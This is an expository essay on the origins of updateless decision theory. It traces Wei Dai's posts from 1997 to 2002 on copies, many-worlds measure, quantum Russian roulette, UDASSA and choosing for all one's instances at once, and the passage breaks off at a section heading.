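# Updateless Decision Theory 1.0: Its Origins, Its Algorithm and Its Missing Game Theory

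## The basic ideas: causal choice, updating on evidence, and many worlds

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, published on the web forum LessWrong in August 2009. Dai revised it six months later, and the original version is now called UDT 1.0. Vladimir Slepnev summarized the theory in *another attempt to explain udt* (2010) as "You're all your copies at once." An agent using UDT 1.0 treats its decision as determining what its decision algorithm outputs for a given input. That algorithm may be running in more than one place, since a copy of the agent also runs it and a machine that predicts the agent may run something equivalent. The agent considers the consequences in all of these places, without first discarding the possible universes that its observations seem to rule out.

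Wei Dai (2009) said he wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* because existing theories ran into paradoxes and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who had started LessWrong, seemed unlikely to publish his own alternative soon. In many of these paradoxes, an agent would like to commit in advance to one act, but when the moment comes its decision theory favors another. This is usually called dynamic inconsistency, and LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* treats it as the main motive for the theory. Dai also had an older motive, which was to find a decision theory for beings who have copies and for whom the question "which one am I?" may have no useful answer.

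### Expected utility, causes and evidence

All the theories discussed here start from expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σₑ P(e if a) × u(e)

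Here *a* is the act, *e* runs over the outcomes and *u* is the utility function. Most of the disagreement is about how to interpret the word "if".

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that either way she would have had more fun not studying, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying. To illustrate the correct calculation with invented numbers, suppose passing is worth 10, a free evening is worth 3, and the exam is equally likely to be hard or easy. If she studies, she passes a hard exam with probability 0.8 and an easy one for certain. If she does not, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The expected value of studying is then 10 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 9, and that of not studying is 10 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) +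 3 = 8.

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) interpret the "if" differently. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) writes both in a form that isolates the difference. Let *s* be a hidden state, a fact the agent cannot see when it acts, such as the difficulty of the exam.

CDT: choose the *a* that maximizes Σₑ Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s) u(e)

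EDT: choose the *a* that maximizes Σₑ Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s | a) u(e)

A CDT agent keeps its belief about *s* at P(s) whichever act it considers, because the act does not cause *s*. Alignment Forum's *Causal decision theories* describes this as picturing the universe as it will be at the moment of action, changing only the physical act, and running the laws of physics forward. An EDT agent instead uses P(s | a), the probability of *s* given that it performs *a*, so the act can serve as evidence about things it does not affect. In the student's case, both theories give 9 against 8, because her decision to study tells her nothing about how hard the exam is, and so P(s | a) equals P(s).

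CDT and EDT can recommend different acts when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Everitt and colleagues use the example of a parasite that makes its hosts ill and attracts them to cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and does not cause infection, but infected people pet kittens more often. A CDT agent pets the kitten. An EDT agent may refrain, because petting would be evidence of having the parasite. The philosopher David Lewis dismissed this kind of reasoning as "an irrational policy of managing the news". *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) cites Lewis's complaint along with a partial defense by Ellery Eells, who argued that an agent with enough self-knowledge mostly avoids the error. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a reliable predictor and two boxes, the CDT agent ends up poorer than the EDT agent.

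### Updating, and choosing a policy

Updating means replacing prior probabilities with probabilities conditional on an observation *o*. The rule is Bayes' theorem:

P(s | o) = P(o | s) × P(s) / P(o)

Suppose the student's teacher hints at a hard exam with probability 0.8 if the exam is hard and 0.2 if it is easy. After a hint, the probability of a hard exam rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so studying is worth 8.4 and a free evening 6.2. Without a hint, the probability falls to 0.2, so studying is worth 9.6 and a free evening 9.8. She should therefore study only if the teacher gives a hint.

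She could also have chosen a policy beforehand, which is a complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs. Of the four possible policies, studying only after a hint has an expected value of 0.5 × 8.4 + 0.5 × 9.8 = 9.1, always studying 9.0, never studying 8.0, and studying only when there is no hint 7.9. So the best policy contains the same acts she would choose one at a time by updating. A student following UDT 1.0 chooses these acts too. When she hears the hint, she still considers the worlds in which the teacher stayed silent, but those worlds contribute the same amount whatever she does after a hint, so they cancel out of the comparison.

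This agreement fails when the agent's response to one observation affects worlds in which it never makes that observation. Soares and Fallenstein give a blackmail example in which a researcher has the source code of a wealthy trading program and can predict its behavior perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will cost both parties at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day, but will release it only if quite sure that the program will pay. A CDT program that sees the virus updates on that fact and pays, because paying $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher predicts this and so releases the virus. If the program's policy were to refuse, the researcher would not release the virus and the program would lose nothing.

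Soares and Fallenstein point out that the CDT program would have paid beforehand for the chance to bind itself to refusing. But if the blackmailer releases viruses regardless of predictions, refusing costs at least $50 million more than paying. UDT 1.0 drops updating, but it still chooses one output for the one input it has received. Dai's revision, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy.

### Many worlds

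Timelines' *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists two mailing-list messages from early 1998, more than a decade before UDT 1.0, titled "lost in the many worlds" and "relative state and decoherence". Their background is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which dates to Hugh Everett in 1957. On this view, a quantum experiment with several possible outcomes has all of them, each in its own branch, or world. A single quantum state describes the whole universe and evolves deterministically. The experimenter's body and brain are part of that state, so the experimenter branches too, and afterwards one successor has seen outcome A and another outcome B.

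Each branch has a weight, which is the squared magnitude of its coefficient in the universal quantum state. The June 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) calls this the branch's "measure of existence". The weights add up to 1 and match the probabilities of ordinary quantum theory. But if outcome A has weight 1/3 and outcome B has weight 2/3, it is hard to see what the 1/3 is a probability *of*, since both outcomes happen and the experimenter knows it.

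In the physicist Lev Vaidman's answer, the experimenter takes a sleeping pill, sleeps through the measurement, and wakes in room A or room B according to the result. Before opening their eyes, each successor is in a definite room but does not know which, so there is something to be uncertain about. The value 1/3 still has to come from a separate postulate, and whether this kind of uncertainty can ground quantum probability remains highly controversial.

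The dispute matters less for practical choice than one might expect. If the experimenter cares about each successor world in proportion to its weight, expected utility works as before. A bet that wins 30 in A and loses 9 in B is worth 1/3 × 30 − 2/3 × 9 = 4, and a person who believes in a single random outcome calculates the same value. But the dispute does matter for updating. The successor who has seen A will normally give B probability zero, which is harmless if only one outcome occurs, because B never happened. In a branching universe, B still exists with two thirds of the weight, so an agent whose decision has some bearing on events in B has a reason to keep including B in the expected utility.

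### Agents inside the world they reason about

An experimenter who is part of the quantum state is an embedded agent, one that is inside the world it reasons about and made of the same material. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the idea with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to results and look for the best input. Emmy plays real life, where her action is one more fact about her environment, which may contain other copies of her.

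A world program is a program that represents a possible universe. An instance is one run of a decision algorithm, either physical or simulated, so a single world program can contain several instances of Emmy.

Emmy's difficulty is sharpest if she is a deterministic program. Suppose that her code, given a certain input, always takes a ten-dollar bill when it could take a five. We want to know what would have happened if she had taken the five, but no run of that code on that input contains such an event. Randomizing doesn't remove the difficulty, because, as *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out, a program that decides to flip a coin still reaches that decision by deterministic steps. People face a version of the same puzzle. Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing a paper by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, sets out two natural thoughts about a person in a world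 with deterministic laws: if the person had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been broken, and the initial state of the universe would have been the same. It is not at all clear that both can be true.

A CDT agent evaluates each action by imagining an outside intervention that sets its output. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) gives the example of a robot in a cellular automaton, a grid world that runs on simple local rules. The robot simulates what would happen if something replaced the output signal of its decision-making component with a 0, and then with a 1. This gives definite results once someone has specified where the component begins and ends. But it also assumes that every other instance of the same code runs as before, which is odd if the code produced the signal.

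An EDT agent conditions on the act, and the conditional probability of S given A is P(S & A) / P(A). If the agent knows its own code well enough to be certain that it will not do A, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A little uncertainty makes the formula usable, but it can still lead to bad choices. Suppose the agent would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Conditional on turning right, it should then expect the problems that damaged circuits cause, so it will keep turning left even where the right-hand road is better.

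Reasoning by strict proof can go wrong as well. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that knows its own source code and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It searches for a proof that taking the five leads to more money than taking the ten. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose there is a proof of the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0". Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five. The first half of the sentence is then true, and so is the second, because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. This argument proves that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the sentence is provable, so the agent does take the five. An agent that acts on the shortest proof it can find takes the ten here, but the problem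 returns when the universe is harder to predict.

An agent using UDT 1.0 imagines changing the output of its algorithm, considered as a mathematical object, so the output changes in every program that runs the algorithm on the same input. This includes the agent's other instances, which CDT leaves untouched. Imagining an output that the algorithm does not return means supposing a false mathematical statement, and Dai left working out what follows from it to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine".

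### The prisoner's dilemma

Other instances matter most when they are the other players in a game. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

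Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates. If *p* does not depend on one's own choice, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1, so defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium here, since a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. It is the only one, because a player who cooperates can always gain by defecting instead. For example, a player who switches alone from mutual cooperation goes from 2 to 3.

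Now suppose the players are two instances of one deterministic program in identical situations, so only the outcomes 2, 2 and 1, 1 can occur. A CDT agent still defects, because its act has no causal effect on the other instance, and many decision theorists hold that this is the rational choice. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, and they think cooperation can be rational even if the other player is not a perfect copy. If the other player matches one's choice 90% of the time, the expected payoff conditional on cooperating is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and conditional on defecting it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The definition of Nash equilibrium assumes that one player's choice can change while the other's stays fixed. This is false for two instances of one program, and it is unclear how far it holds for two programs that merely resemble each other.

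### Chronology, 1997 to 2010

The relevant entries in Timelines' list of Dai's publications start on September 20, 1997, when Dai sent the Extropians mailing list a "copying related probability question". In January 1998 Dai announced a new list, everything-list, for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist, and posted there on probability and decision theory that March. Dai wrote messages on choice without anthropic reasoning (reasoning about which observer one is) in 2001 and on "a framework for multiverse decision theory" in August 2002. On March 29, 2006, Dai posted what Dai later called "a 2006 proto-UDT", the phrase Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory* uses for it. Vladimir Nesov introduced the counterfactual mugging problem on LessWrong on March 19, 2009, and Dai posted UDT 1.0 there on August 13. Dai published UDT 1.1 in February 2010, and Yudkowsky's timeless decision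 theory came out as a paper that year.

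## Quantum Russian roulette: choosing in a branching universe, 1997 to 1999

That chronology begins with a puzzle that Dai (1997) posted to the Extropians list, a forum for people interested in future technology. In *copying related probability question*, an experimenter gives a volunteer a sleeping pill and flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the experimenter makes an exact copy of the volunteer and wakes both in separate, identical rooms. If it lands tails, the experimenter wakes only the volunteer. Nobody who wakes can tell whether they are the original or the clone. The experimenter asks everyone who wakes how likely it is that they are a clone and that the coin landed heads, then tells the original "you are not a clone" and asks about heads again.

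Dai thought there were two possible sets of correct answers:

| | I am a clone | Heads | Heads, once I know I am the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Set A** | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| **Set B** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Set A assigns probability 1/2 each to heads and tails, then splits the probability of heads equally between the original and the clone, giving each 1/4. Someone who learns that they are the original is left with 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so the probability of heads becomes 1/3. Set B assigns equal probability to each person who might be waking up (the original after heads, the clone after heads, and the original after tails). Dai preferred set B but admitted that his justifications were "not terribly convincing".

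Dai recalled in 2012 that when he wrote the question he "had no interest in AI at all" and was thinking about how humans would deal with probabilities once minds can be copied. He said this in a comment under his *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*, whose first link goes to the 1997 message. Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are the last two of the list's ten entries. Several of the others concern copies or many worlds: the Sleeping Beauty puzzle (a coin decides whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of the other time), uncertainty about which observer one is, quantum suicide, and how to decide anything if all possible worlds exist. Dai also listed the question of what decisions are.

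### Bets and clones

Yudkowsky (1997), replying on the same thread, defended the 1/3 in set A with an analogy. Someone flips coin A and, if it lands heads, flips coin B. You get $20 only if B also lands heads. If you did not get $20, the probability that A landed tails is 2/3. "You are not a clone" seemed to him to be the same kind of evidence as not getting the $20.

Dai (1997) answered the next day with a bet. An original who gives heads a probability of 1/3 should be willing to accept a bet that loses $3 on heads and wins $1.50 on tails, since they would expect to break even. But there is exactly one original in every run of the experiment, and the coin is fair, so the experimenter makes an average profit of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 75 cents per run. Dai also asked what happens if the clone is slightly defective, or dies immediately after waking. Yudkowsky agreed that the answer would be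 1/2 if heads only caused a glass of water to boil, so the answer would have to change from 1/3 to 1/2 somewhere between a perfect clone and a glass of water.

A probability is enough to determine which bets are good here only because just the originals bet. If clones bet too, the answer also depends on how much a clone values money that goes to another clone. Bostrom (1997) pointed out on the same thread that a clone may or may not value that money as much as its own.

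In October, *many minds interpretation of probability* (Dai, 1997) proposed a definition that yields set B. The probability of a statement, for a given person, is the fraction of minds in the same state as that person's that live in worlds where the statement is true. If there are 100 worlds, with heads in half of them, then 50 of the 100 minds are in heads worlds before the volunteer falls asleep. Afterwards there are 150 minds, 100 of them in heads worlds, so the probability has risen to 2/3. But the volunteer has learned nothing in between, since waking in such a room was certain all along. Yudkowsky had noted that Bayesian probabilities should change only in response to new information. Dai concluded that the Bayesian interpretation "seems to fail when cloning is involved".

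### The roulette player

If copying people can change a probability, killing them can too. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, Euan Squires described a game in 1994 in which a quantum measurement decides whether a device instantly kills the player. On the many-worlds interpretation, the player always survives in some branch. Nobody can observe their own instant death, so survival is the only result the player can observe. It seems to follow that the player should expect to survive with probability 1.

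Dai raised a version of this on the everything-list on February 21, 1998, in a message that Timelines lists as "another paradox and a solution". An experimenter arranges with an assistant to die in some branches, and the assistant and the surviving experimenters share the gains. Dai used the physicist Max Tegmark's notation P(X|Y) for the probability that someone who has perceived Y so far will perceive X after some time. If this probability excludes branches without a perceiver, an experimenter who dies in every losing branch should be certain of perceiving a win. Dai thought there must be something wrong with a theory that makes playing Russian roulette rational, and added that, if nothing else, the number of people who believe it will dwindle very quickly.

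Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, replied that it depends on the player's goals. If we cared only about the average standard of living, it might be rational to kill the poor. Likewise, someone who cared only about the average prosperity of their future continuations might rationally kill the poorest 99% of them. But Bostrom argued that we also care about how many continuations enjoy a given standard of living.

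Suppose there are 100 branches of equal weight. In one, the player wins $1 million, and in the other 99, the device kills the player. Suppose also that the player values surviving without the prize at $2 million and death at zero.

| | Decline | Play |
|---|---|---|
| **Branches with a survivor** | 100 | 1 |
| **Value in each of them** | $2 million | $3 million |
| **Average over survivors** | $2 million | $3 million |
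| **Total over all branches** | $200 million | $3 million |

If survival is worth *v*, playing raises the average from *v* to *v* + $1 million. A player who wants the highest average would therefore accept these odds for any *v*, even for a prize of one cent. A player who wants the highest total declines unless *v* + $1 million is more than 100*v*, which means valuing their own life at less than about $10,101.

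Dividing the totals by 100 gives $2 million for declining and $30,000 for playing. These are also the expected values for someone who believes in a single universe and a 1% chance of survival. The many-worlds view therefore does not by itself give anyone a reason to play. The reason comes from excluding the branches in which the player dies from the average, and a person in a single universe who ignored every outcome in which they died would play too.

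The killing also produces no money. If the 99 losers went home instead, the total would be $201 million and the average $2.01 million. Killing them raises the average to $3 million only because they are no longer counted. *Quantum suicide what worlds count* (2012) describes a lottery in which two strangers each stake the same sum and a quantum event kills one of them and leaves the pot to the other. Here too, the survivor would be just as rich if the loser had gone home without the money.

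The argument came back in January 1999, when Hal Finney, a programmer and a regular on the list, suggested that people who kill themselves when things go wrong increase the fraction of their near-copies that have good experiences. In *Measure again*, the physicist Jacques Mallah attacked this as a confusion about measure, the list's word for the weight of a branch or an observer. He distinguished "effective probabilities" from unnormalized measure. In the example above, killing the losers raises the winner's share of the survivors from 1% to 100% but leaves the winner's measure at 1/100 of the original total.

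### Choosing which branch to enter

Bostrom explained what the player should compare, but he assumed that the decision affects something. Dai was not sure that it could. In a passage that Bostrom (1998) quoted in an April reply, Dai wrote that one can normally define the effects of a choice as the events that would not have occurred without it. But if all possible universes exist, he argued, there is no other totality of universes in which the choice is missing or has a different measure. Bostrom asked why there couldn't be one.

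As one way out, Dai considered the idea that a decision cannot change the wave function, the quantum state of the whole universe, but selects the branch into which one's consciousness continues. Dai later dropped this idea, and described it in a comment under the 2012 list as an example of an approach in which quantum immortality was "sort of baked in", since consciousness presumably cannot continue into a branch where there is no living brain. *MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience* illustrates such a rule with a decision tree. One unbroken line of conscious faces runs from the root to a single leaf, and all the other faces are zombies, which behave normally but experience nothing. The roulette player's line has to end at the prize, so the players who lose and die in other branches are zombies.

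This view leaves the decision unexplained. Deciding is something a brain does, so it is already part of the fixed wave function. If the player's brain decides to play in some branches and to decline in others, both decisions happen, and something else has to determine which one the consciousness follows. It is also hard to see how a decision could help anyone else. A surgeon who decides to operate would not make the patient's survival more common, because the branches and their weights are fixed. The surgeon would only be choosing which outcome to witness. The supposed zombies also have the same memories as the conscious successor and would insist just as firmly that they are conscious.

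Dai credited UDT with making it possible to understand what decisions are and how wave functions can depend on them. A commenter on the 2012 list objected that quantum immortality did not belong on it. The commenter thought the hard part was turning intuitions into preferences about branches, and that once someone has done that, CDT and EDT lead to the same act as UDT. This seems right for the roulette game, because all the disagreement in the table comes from what the player values. But it doesn't explain how a decision can affect a universe that already contains every outcome, which was Dai's question.

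By January 1999 Dai doubted that consciousness flows forward, and wrote to Finney that the flow was an illusion (Dai, 1999). Dai reasoned that if consciousness flows and some threads of it end, one should expect to experience nothing, and if it flows and no thread ends, one should expect immortality. If it does not flow, one should expect to experience exactly what one is experiencing now. Dai guessed that most people would find immortality most appealing, but preferred the view without flow because it was simplest. On that view, there is no stream of consciousness for a decision to direct.

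### Probability as a part of decision theory

In a message of March 15, 1998, titled "probability and decision theory", Dai asked whether probability has any meaning outside decision theory. He thought that it does not, so the real question is how to choose a decision theory. Testing decision theories by how well they predict what real agents do would be circular, because judging predictions requires probabilities. Dai tentatively suggested giving decision theory two roles, a normative one (how one should act) and a positive one (how others do act), and perhaps using a different theory for each. The probabilities in the normative theory could then be used to judge the positive one, but Dai admitted that this left no basis for choosing the normative theory. Finney (1998), who quoted much of the message in a reply the next day, did not see why the two theories should differ, since people who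 follow a theory of how to act are also described by it. He suggested studying which kinds of probabilistic reasoning would evolve in a toy universe of replicators.

### Weighting observers by complexity

Dai nevertheless spent much of the next year looking for an objective measure over observers. In June 1998, *possibilities for I and Q* (Dai, 1998) listed several candidates. One gave every moment of an observer's experience the full weight of its world, and gave simpler worlds more weight. Dai rejected it immediately, because a trivial program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually print a number that encodes any given brain state, and such programs would outweigh everything else.

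The proposal of January 1999, which later got the name UDASSA, deals with the counting program by charging for the cost of finding the observer as well as the cost of producing the universe. As Finney (2005), in *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure*, reconstructed it, if the shortest program that generates a universe is *n* bits long, and the shortest program that reads the universe's output and extracts a particular observer-moment is *m* bits long, that universe contributes

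1 / 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ

to the observer-moment's measure. Each additional bit halves the contribution. The counting program has a very small *n*, but picking one brain state out of its output takes about as much information as writing the state down, which Finney put at gigabytes or more. For a universe like the visible one, he estimated that *m* could be less than 1,000 bits. The name combines the universal distribution, which weights patterns by how likely a random program is to produce them, with the "absolute self-selection assumption". *Summary of UDASSA*, also by Finney, explains the latter as the assumption that you should regard your present observer-moment as randomly selected from all observer-moments.

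The formula has the odd consequence that large, slow brains have more measure than small, fast ones, because they are easier to locate. Finney inferred that moving one's mind to a tiny, very fast computer might be like "taking a large chance of dying", and he was inclined to accept this. He was more worried about the many-worlds interpretation, because specifying one brain among all the branches might take more bits than writing out the brain state directly. A branching universe would then contribute almost nothing to anyone's measure, even though the theory grew out of discussions of such universes.

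It also doesn't settle the 1997 coin question without further assumptions. Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* makes this point about Sleeping Beauty, and the same point applies to Dai's volunteer. If the three possible people are equally easy to specify, each gets a third of the measure and heads has probability 2/3, as in set B. If instead one bit specifies the coin and heads needs a second bit to distinguish the original from the clone, the two people in the heads case share half the measure and heads has probability 1/2, as in set A.

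Dai gave up UDASSA before developing UDT. *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* reproduces his reasons from September 2007. Some were technical. The distribution can be defined on infinitely many universal computers, with no evident reason to prefer one, and there may be mathematical structures that no computer can generate. The most telling objection came from a thought experiment. A mad scientist has imprisoned you in a simulation and rolls a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. He then asks whether it landed on 0, and supports your family if you are right. All the copies are identical and give the same answer. Across the ten possible universes there are 100 observers, and 91 of them are in the universe where the die landed on 0, so the self-selection assumption gives that outcome a probability of 0.91. Yet answering "no" gets your family supported in nine of the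 ten universes, and answering "yes" in only one. Dai would answer "no", because the number of copies in a universe makes no difference to the family. On this view, the measures that matter are those of the outcomes one's decisions affect. Dai suggested interpreting them as how much one cares about each outcome, so they can be subjective.

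## The oracle and the coin bet: choosing for every copy at once, 2001 to 2006

Dai's argument about the ten-sided die relied on a way of deciding that he had described six years earlier, in *no need for anthropic reasoning* (February 2001). There he proposed that people stop asking how likely they are to be one observer or another. Anthropic reasoning needs a reference class, the set of observers you treat yourself as randomly drawn from, and Dai considered the choice of this class a serious problem. Most proposed classes exclude machines without consciousness, but Dai saw that such a machine could still make good use of a theory about all possible universes.

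His example is an oracle, a non-sentient machine that pursues some goal, such as social welfare, by answering the questions people send it. When a question arrives, the oracle does the following:

1. It simulates all possible worlds and finds every instance of itself that has significant measure and is about to answer this question.
2. For each possible answer, it computes approximately what would happen across all the worlds if every one of those instances gave that answer.
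3. It gives the answer whose consequences score highest on its value function.

The oracle chooses the answer *a* that maximizes V(C(a)), where C(a) is the state of all the worlds when every instance answers *a*, and V is the value function. The formula has no term for the probability of being one instance rather than another.

Dai claimed that people can follow the same procedure. Suppose someone offers you a bet on a coin that has already landed. You know that the coin landed heads in some worlds and tails in others, and that both kinds of world contain copies of you who can't tell which kind they are in. You can then compare the outcomes if all the copies accept and if all of them refuse.

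### A ticket that pays on tails

Suppose an experimenter flips a fair coin and wakes one instance of you after heads and two after tails, all in identical rooms. (In the 1997 question, heads produced the extra person.) Each instance can buy a ticket for *c* dollars that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. The heads world and the tails world each have weight 1/2, and all the instances act alike.

| | Result after heads | Result after tails | Value of buying | Break-even price |
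|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Every instance's winnings count** | −c | 2(1 − c) | 1 − 3c/2 | 2/3 |
| **One payout per world counts** | −c | 1 − c | 1/2 − c | 1/2 |

The second row applies if, for example, the instances share a bank account and the experimenter charges for and honors only one ticket per world. It also applies if each instance has its own money but you care about the average result in each world. At a price of 60 cents, buying is worth 10 cents in the first row and minus 10 cents in the second.

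The two sets of answers from 1997 lead to the same two prices. With heads and tails exchanged, set B gives tails a probability of 2/3, so someone who accepts it would pay up to 2/3 of a dollar for their own ticket. Someone who accepts set A gives tails a probability of 1/2 and would pay up to 50 cents. Under Dai's procedure, the two buyers can give the worlds equal weight and still pay different prices because they disagree about whose money matters.

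Combining the two methods is a mistake because it counts the second instance twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. A buyer who raises the probability of tails to 2/3 and also counts the winnings of both instances values the purchase at −c/3 + (2/3) × 2(1 − c), which is positive for any price below 80 cents. But at 75 cents the instances together lose an average of 12.5 cents per run. An agent that chooses for all its instances therefore has to keep the weights it gave the worlds before it woke up.

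Stuart Armstrong (2011) later developed a formal theory of such choices in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. He looks for the correct decision in Sleeping Beauty and related problems without first calculating an anthropic probability, and shows that selfish and altruistic agents can decide differently. Selfish agents are harder for Dai's procedure to handle. An instance that wants money only for itself doesn't know which instance it is, so it still needs some way to weigh the two people in the tails world against the one in the heads world. The oracle avoids this difficulty because all its instances have the same goal.

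### Whether measure is a fact or a preference

Jacques Mallah, who had criticized the arguments for quantum suicide in 1999, replied that Dai still needed measure because the oracle uses it to decide which of its instances are significant. Mallah also thought that any reasonable goal would depend on how much conscious thought of various kinds exists. An example is maximizing the number of thoughts happier than "life sucks". To evaluate such a goal, the oracle would have to identify conscious thoughts in a mathematical model of the world and measure them. He did grant Dai that decision theory differs usefully from anthropic reasoning, because a utility function can include people who never think about anthropic questions, while a reference class might leave them out.

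Dai answered that one can care about any property of "the entire structure of computation". A goal could ignore consciousness, or it could treat people in a simulation differently from people at one's own level of reality. He saw nothing unreasonable in either, as long as the goal was well defined and was not self-defeating or contradictory. This is a fair reply to Mallah's claim that conscious thoughts must be what counts, but it leaves open how much weight each world should get. The coin bet above gives each world a weight of 1/2, and the break-even prices would change if the heads world had more weight.

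In December, Dai (2001) asked in *relevance of the real measure* why anyone has to use those weights. Suppose there are just two universes, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment gives result "a" in A and "b" in B. Before the experiment, someone offers you an even bet of $10 on "a". If you care about the universes in proportion to their measure, the bet is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = $8. If you care only about what happens in B, you should refuse it, and Dai could find no error in that preference.

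Hal Finney objected that measure indicates what you are likely to experience. In a single universe with a 90% chance of "a", someone could decide to care only about the unlikely result, which would be "rational in a certain sense" but would turn out badly. Dai thought the cases differ because evolution would eliminate people with such preferences in a single universe. In the multiverse, the person who cares only about B does very well in B, where you do badly, so each of you succeeds in the universe you care about. Finney replied that the two positions are not symmetrical, because each of us is more likely to encounter the high-measure universe.

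Finney also considered two simulated worlds with conscious inhabitants. A programmer cannot give one world a measure of 0.9 by typing that number into a settings file, since this changes nothing for the people inside, but running it nine times as often as the other might work. Dai pointed out that the inhabitants would not notice the extra runs either, and saw no obvious reason for them to care nine times as much about that world. As for universes we will never observe, he noted that people write wills and set up foundations whose effects they will not live to see.

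Dai ended by proposing that all possible universes exist but that there is no objective measure over them. On this view, a measure is part of a person's utility function, a position he repeated in 2007 when he argued against UDASSA. The choice of measure still has practical consequences. The Speed Prior, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, gives more weight to universes that a computer can generate quickly. According to Dai, someone who used those weights to decide how much to care about each universe should act as if large-scale quantum computers were impossible.

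This proposal deals with Mallah's objection by reclassifying the weights as preferences. That is consistent, but Finney wanted measure to explain why we see an orderly world and can predict what it will do next, and our preferences don't explain that. Dai answered, much as he had in 1998, that a prediction has no clear meaning without a decision theory.

### Amnesiacs and televisions

The coin bet involves only copies of one person. Two weeks after the oracle post, Dai described a puzzle about two strangers, which Mallah quoted in his reply. Alice and Bob have temporary amnesia and sit in identical virtual environments. Anyone who pushes button 1 loses $9. Button 2 wins $10 for Alice and loses $10 for Bob. If each thinks they are equally likely to be either person, button 2 has an expected value of zero, so both will push it.

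Now suppose that Bob's mind runs on hardware that gives it much more measure. If *p* is the probability of being Bob, button 2 has an expected payoff of 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p dollars. When *p* exceeds 0.95, this is worse than losing $9, so both people push button 1. In a second round, the experimenter reverses the payoffs of button 2 and swaps the hardware. Both push button 1 again, and each has now lost $18. If they had pushed button 2 both times, each would have won $10 and lost $10.

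Mallah saw no paradox here. He thought two people who valued Alice's and Bob's money equally would push button 2 if they knew about the second round. If they were selfish, they were playing something like a prisoner's dilemma, so both could unsurprisingly end up worse off. George Levy, another list member, argued that amnesia makes Alice and Bob identical by reducing each to a bare "I". Mallah disagreed, because Bob might be evil and like to smoke while Alice is good and likes to play with a yoyo, even if neither remembers these traits. If such traits affect how they decide, one person's choice no longer determines the other's. Dai's oracle looks for instances of itself, but Dai had not said how similar a stranger must be to count as one.

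In June 2002, Dai returned to copies in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect* (Dai, 2002), this time giving them different information. Four copies of you must guess the millionth binary digit of π, which none of them knows. Two of them, A1 and A2, see the correct digit on a screen, while B1 and B2 see the opposite digit. None of them can tell which copy they are. In one version, a correct guess by A1, B1 or B2 wins a television for the original, and a correct guess by A2 wins a stereo for the original.

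If all four guess the digit they see, the original gets a television and a stereo. If all four guess the other digit, the original gets two televisions. Suppose the original values a television alone at 10, a stereo alone at 8, one of each at 18, and two televisions at only 12. A copy that regards itself as a random draw from the four might value guessing the digit it sees at 1/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 8 = 4.5, and guessing the other digit at 1/2 × 10 = 5. It would choose the other digit and leave the original with the worse pair. Dai proposed instead that the copy consider itself to be all four "simultaneously" and compare 18 with 12.

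In Dai's main version, the copies win pleasant experiences for themselves. Finney was not convinced by this version. He argued that you tire of apples by the twentieth one, but if apples are your favorite fruit and you have copies in 20 separate universes, you do best if every copy eats apples, because the value of separate experiences should add up. Dai replied that a person may value variety among their copies. On June 27 he retracted his claim that the self-sampling assumption is incorrect and said he had probably misused it. The television example supports the retraction. A copy can assign a probability of 1/4 to each identity and still get the right answer if it considers the total the original receives when all four copies follow the same strategy, because that total is the same whichever copy it is.

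### The 2002 framework and causal reasoning

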